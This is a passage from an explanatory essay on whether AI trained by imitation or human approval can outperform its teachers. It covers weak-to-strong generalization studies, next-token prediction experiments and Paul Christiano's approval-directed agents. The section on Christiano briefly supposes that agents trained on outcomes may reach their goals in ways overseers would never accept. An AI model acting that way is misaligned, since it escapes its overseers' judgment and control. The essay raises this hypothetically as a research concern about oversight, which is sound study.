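DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, applied this method to a model that had only learned to predict text. It reported in 2025 that the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved over 70 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, up from about 16 percent before the training. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and results in 2026 have been stronger. Both developers had used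 reinforcement learning, but neither published scores for the same model without it, so we can't tell from these results how well imitation alone could have done.

### The same model before and after

A few experiments do report results both with and without the later stage:

| Task and measure | Imitation only | With the later stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts: share scoring 7 out of 7 | 20% | 45% | Preference training |
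| Answers written with a web browser: win rate against the demonstrators | About 37% | 56% | A reward model chose the best of 64 answers |
| Competition mathematics: problems solved | About 16% | Over 70% | Rewards for correct answers |

With imitation alone, both Stiennon and colleagues' summariser and WebGPT, the browsing model, were behind people, so their entire lead appeared at the later stage. (WebGPT's 37 percent is the estimate worked out earlier.)

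WebGPT's best version was trained only by imitation, and a reward model was used to choose among its answers. Imitation training was enough for it to produce the better answers, but selecting them required the reward model.

The table doesn't separate greater skill from a better fit to the raters' tastes, or show how well imitation would have done with better demonstrations. In mathematics, the rewards may teach a model to reason at greater length, so part of the gain may come from using more computation on each problem. "Imitation only" isn't quite accurate for a recent model, because the web now contains a lot of text that other models wrote.

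Later training can also consist of more imitation. Trained readers preferred human prose to that of prompted chatbots, but they preferred ChatGPT's prose after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned the model on an author's books. The models compared were partly different, but the prompted chatbots had already been through preference training and lacked closer imitation of a better source.

### Models are better at predicting text than people are

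Language models' superhuman skill at next-token prediction clearly comes from imitation alone. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, 60 people played a game in which they read part of a web page, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed the token after it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only between 26 and 32 percent.

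Part of the gap arises because the players hadn't studied how models divide text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, but this filter also removed many rare names that only the models had learned.

Models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to pick the most likely one. Nobody can assign 50,000 probabilities by hand, so a second experiment showed 54 people two candidates, the real next token and one that GPT-2 had proposed, and asked how likely each was. The researchers used these answers to estimate how well people would do at the full task, and concluded that they would do worse than the smallest GPT-2 model. This result is less certain because people are bad at stating probabilities, some players found the scoring confusing, and the estimate is based on only 120 passages.

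The players hadn't written the web pages, so strictly speaking the models didn't outperform the people they imitated. But web authors probably wouldn't be much better than the players at guessing one another's next words.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky gives examples in which predicting a text takes more ability than writing it. Someone who picks the primes 101 and 103 can multiply them and write "10403 = 101 × 103" in a few seconds. A predictor that has seen only "10403 =" has to find the factors. When the primes are very large, nobody has a practical way to factor their product on an ordinary computer. Scientists can also copy an experiment's result from an instrument, while a predictor would have to predict the result.

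An exact imitator of a text could outperform the people who wrote it if both were tested on the same prompts. A perfect predictor would complete "10403 =" with the correct factors because such lines are nearly always correct, and it would do the same for numbers that the writers couldn't have factored. This is consistent with the proof that an exact imitator earns only its demonstrators' average score. In the proof, that average is the score of what people wrote, and here they wrote answers they couldn't have worked out from the preceding text alone.

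Most text doesn't have this property. If a tenth of the people who explain how vaccines work get an important point wrong, a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 will also get it wrong a tenth of the time. It might predict text better than any person, but its explanations would be only as reliable as those it was trained on.

Commenters objected that an actual model may also learn little of the harder skill. Lines with factored numbers are a tiny fraction of the web, so a network can reduce its errors far more by learning ordinary grammar and facts. One commenter compared the argument to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games by choosing at random.

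### Students that outperform their teacher

If prediction gives a model abilities that don't show in its ordinary output, later training might bring them out even when the people supplying the labels are less able than the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

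PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the larger model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is a copy of that larger model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70 percent, the student 80 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is 50 percent. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model that learned from a supervisor at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing when it was very weak. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 percent, which is discouraging because reward models do this job in preference training.

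The gains are surprising because the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's answers. With unlimited data and training, it would copy the supervisor perfectly and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues found students starting to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, students often improved and then got worse within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

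Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. A likely reason is that a larger model can already tell true statements from false ones, for example, and learning to use that distinction is easier than learning all the particular ways a small model goes wrong. Also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, strengthened this tendency. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the added reward raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

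### Where the student's extra skill comes from

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much depends on earlier learning. It kept the supervisor's labels the same and varied how much text the student had been trained on. The students were 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken from successive points in their training. The task was again to predict people's preferences between answers. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not outperform a supervisor with about a billion parameters. Later versions did, and then their scores levelled off.

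This is the reverse of the comparisons in the table above, which kept the starting model fixed and varied the later training. It shows that the supervisor's labels weren't enough unless the student had already learned something useful from text, so much of the student's lead comes from the original imitation stage.

Some of the student's skill does come from the supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 student–supervisor pairs on 15 language tasks:

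| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

These averages imply a PGR of 46 percent. To find the source of the gain, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. On questions that only the student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9 percent of the time. It couldn't have got those answers from the supervisor, so they must have come mainly from its own earlier learning. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the student trained on its labels was right 42.2 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of it is probably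 luck because each question had only two possible answers.

Students also gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. This fits the two earlier explanations of how imitators can outperform those they imitate, since different mistakes can cancel out and different knowledge can be combined.

A student doesn't strictly need prior knowledge to outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that in a simple regression model, a student can beat a teacher with the same capacity and training method. The teacher has to label enough examples for the student to learn from, but not so many that the student also learns the teacher's errors. In another idealised setting, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that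 the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth can cut the student's to a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all. These results show that filtering out a teacher's errors can be enough, but the proofs cover much simpler systems than language models.

The experiments with language models may make the problem look easier than it would be with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who do these tasks well. The students had therefore learned from better examples before they were trained on the weak model's labels. A model supervised by people on a task that nobody does well would have no such text to learn from. It might also copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's,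 because it would have been trained on so much human writing.

Even so, the results suggest how a chatbot could outperform the paid writers and raters who trained it. These people may only have to show it which of its existing abilities to use.

### Can agents built on imitation or approval compete?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop preference training, has proposed building capable agents without rewarding them for results. An imitation-based agent does what a person would do in its place. An approval-directed agent takes the action that a human overseer would rate highest after thinking it over, judging the action itself rather than its outcome. Christiano worries that an agent trained on outcomes, such as profits or games won, may achieve them in ways its overseers would never have accepted. But if his alternatives stay near human skill, agents trained on outcomes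 will outperform them, and developers will have a strong reason to choose the more dangerous kind.

There are good reasons to expect them to lose. Averaging out its teachers' errors raised the first chess network's rating several hundred points above theirs, but it was still an ordinary player. Training on human approval is limited too, because overseers can reward only what they recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, whose training included games against itself, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. An overseer who shared their opinion would have rated it badly. In robotics, *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes robots that did tasks at which their operators almost always failed, but only with added code that blocked risky movements.

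Christiano's main reply is that an agent can imitate something better than one person working alone. Suppose a person has an hour to answer a question and four copies of an assistant that can each do what a person does in an hour. The person splits the question up, hands out the parts and combines the answers, so the team does five hours of work. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, give the person four copies of that, and repeat. If Tₙ is the hours of human work that one assistant is worth after n rounds, then

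Tₙ₊₁ = 1 + 4Tₙ,

which gives 1, 5, 21, 85, 341 and 1,365 hours after five rounds. Every step is imitation, yet the final assistant does in one go what would take a person most of a working year.

This works only if people can split hard problems into parts that someone can solve without seeing the whole, and many problems may not be like that. Mistakes can also build up: if each round preserves 95 percent of the previous round's accuracy, five rounds preserve 77 percent. The closest evidence here is mixed. Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a still larger one. The final model did better on chess puzzles than it did when the smallest model supervised it directly. Early tests showed little improvement on the language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences.

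Overseers can also approve of actions they couldn't have come up with themselves, because judging is often easier than doing, as with the summaries. An overseer who can ask an assistant to explain a strange Go move might well come to approve of it. Approval-directed agents lose less performance as overseers get more help.

Agents trained on outcomes also need outcomes that someone can measure, preferably soon and often. Mathematics, programming and games provide them. But no program can check whether a legal opinion is sound, and it may take ten years to find out whether a health policy worked. In such cases, developers have to use people's judgments, or a model that predicts those judgments, and their agents have the same limit as Christiano's.

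Training on imitation and approval alone will therefore probably do worse than outcome training wherever success is easy to check, but it may do as well where people's judgment is the only available measure. The main uncertainty is how well skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. If practice on a million proofs also makes a model much better at writing legal opinions, outcome training is the better method nearly everywhere. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for steps that overseers approve without knowing the answer. They could then compare the two copies on legal work.
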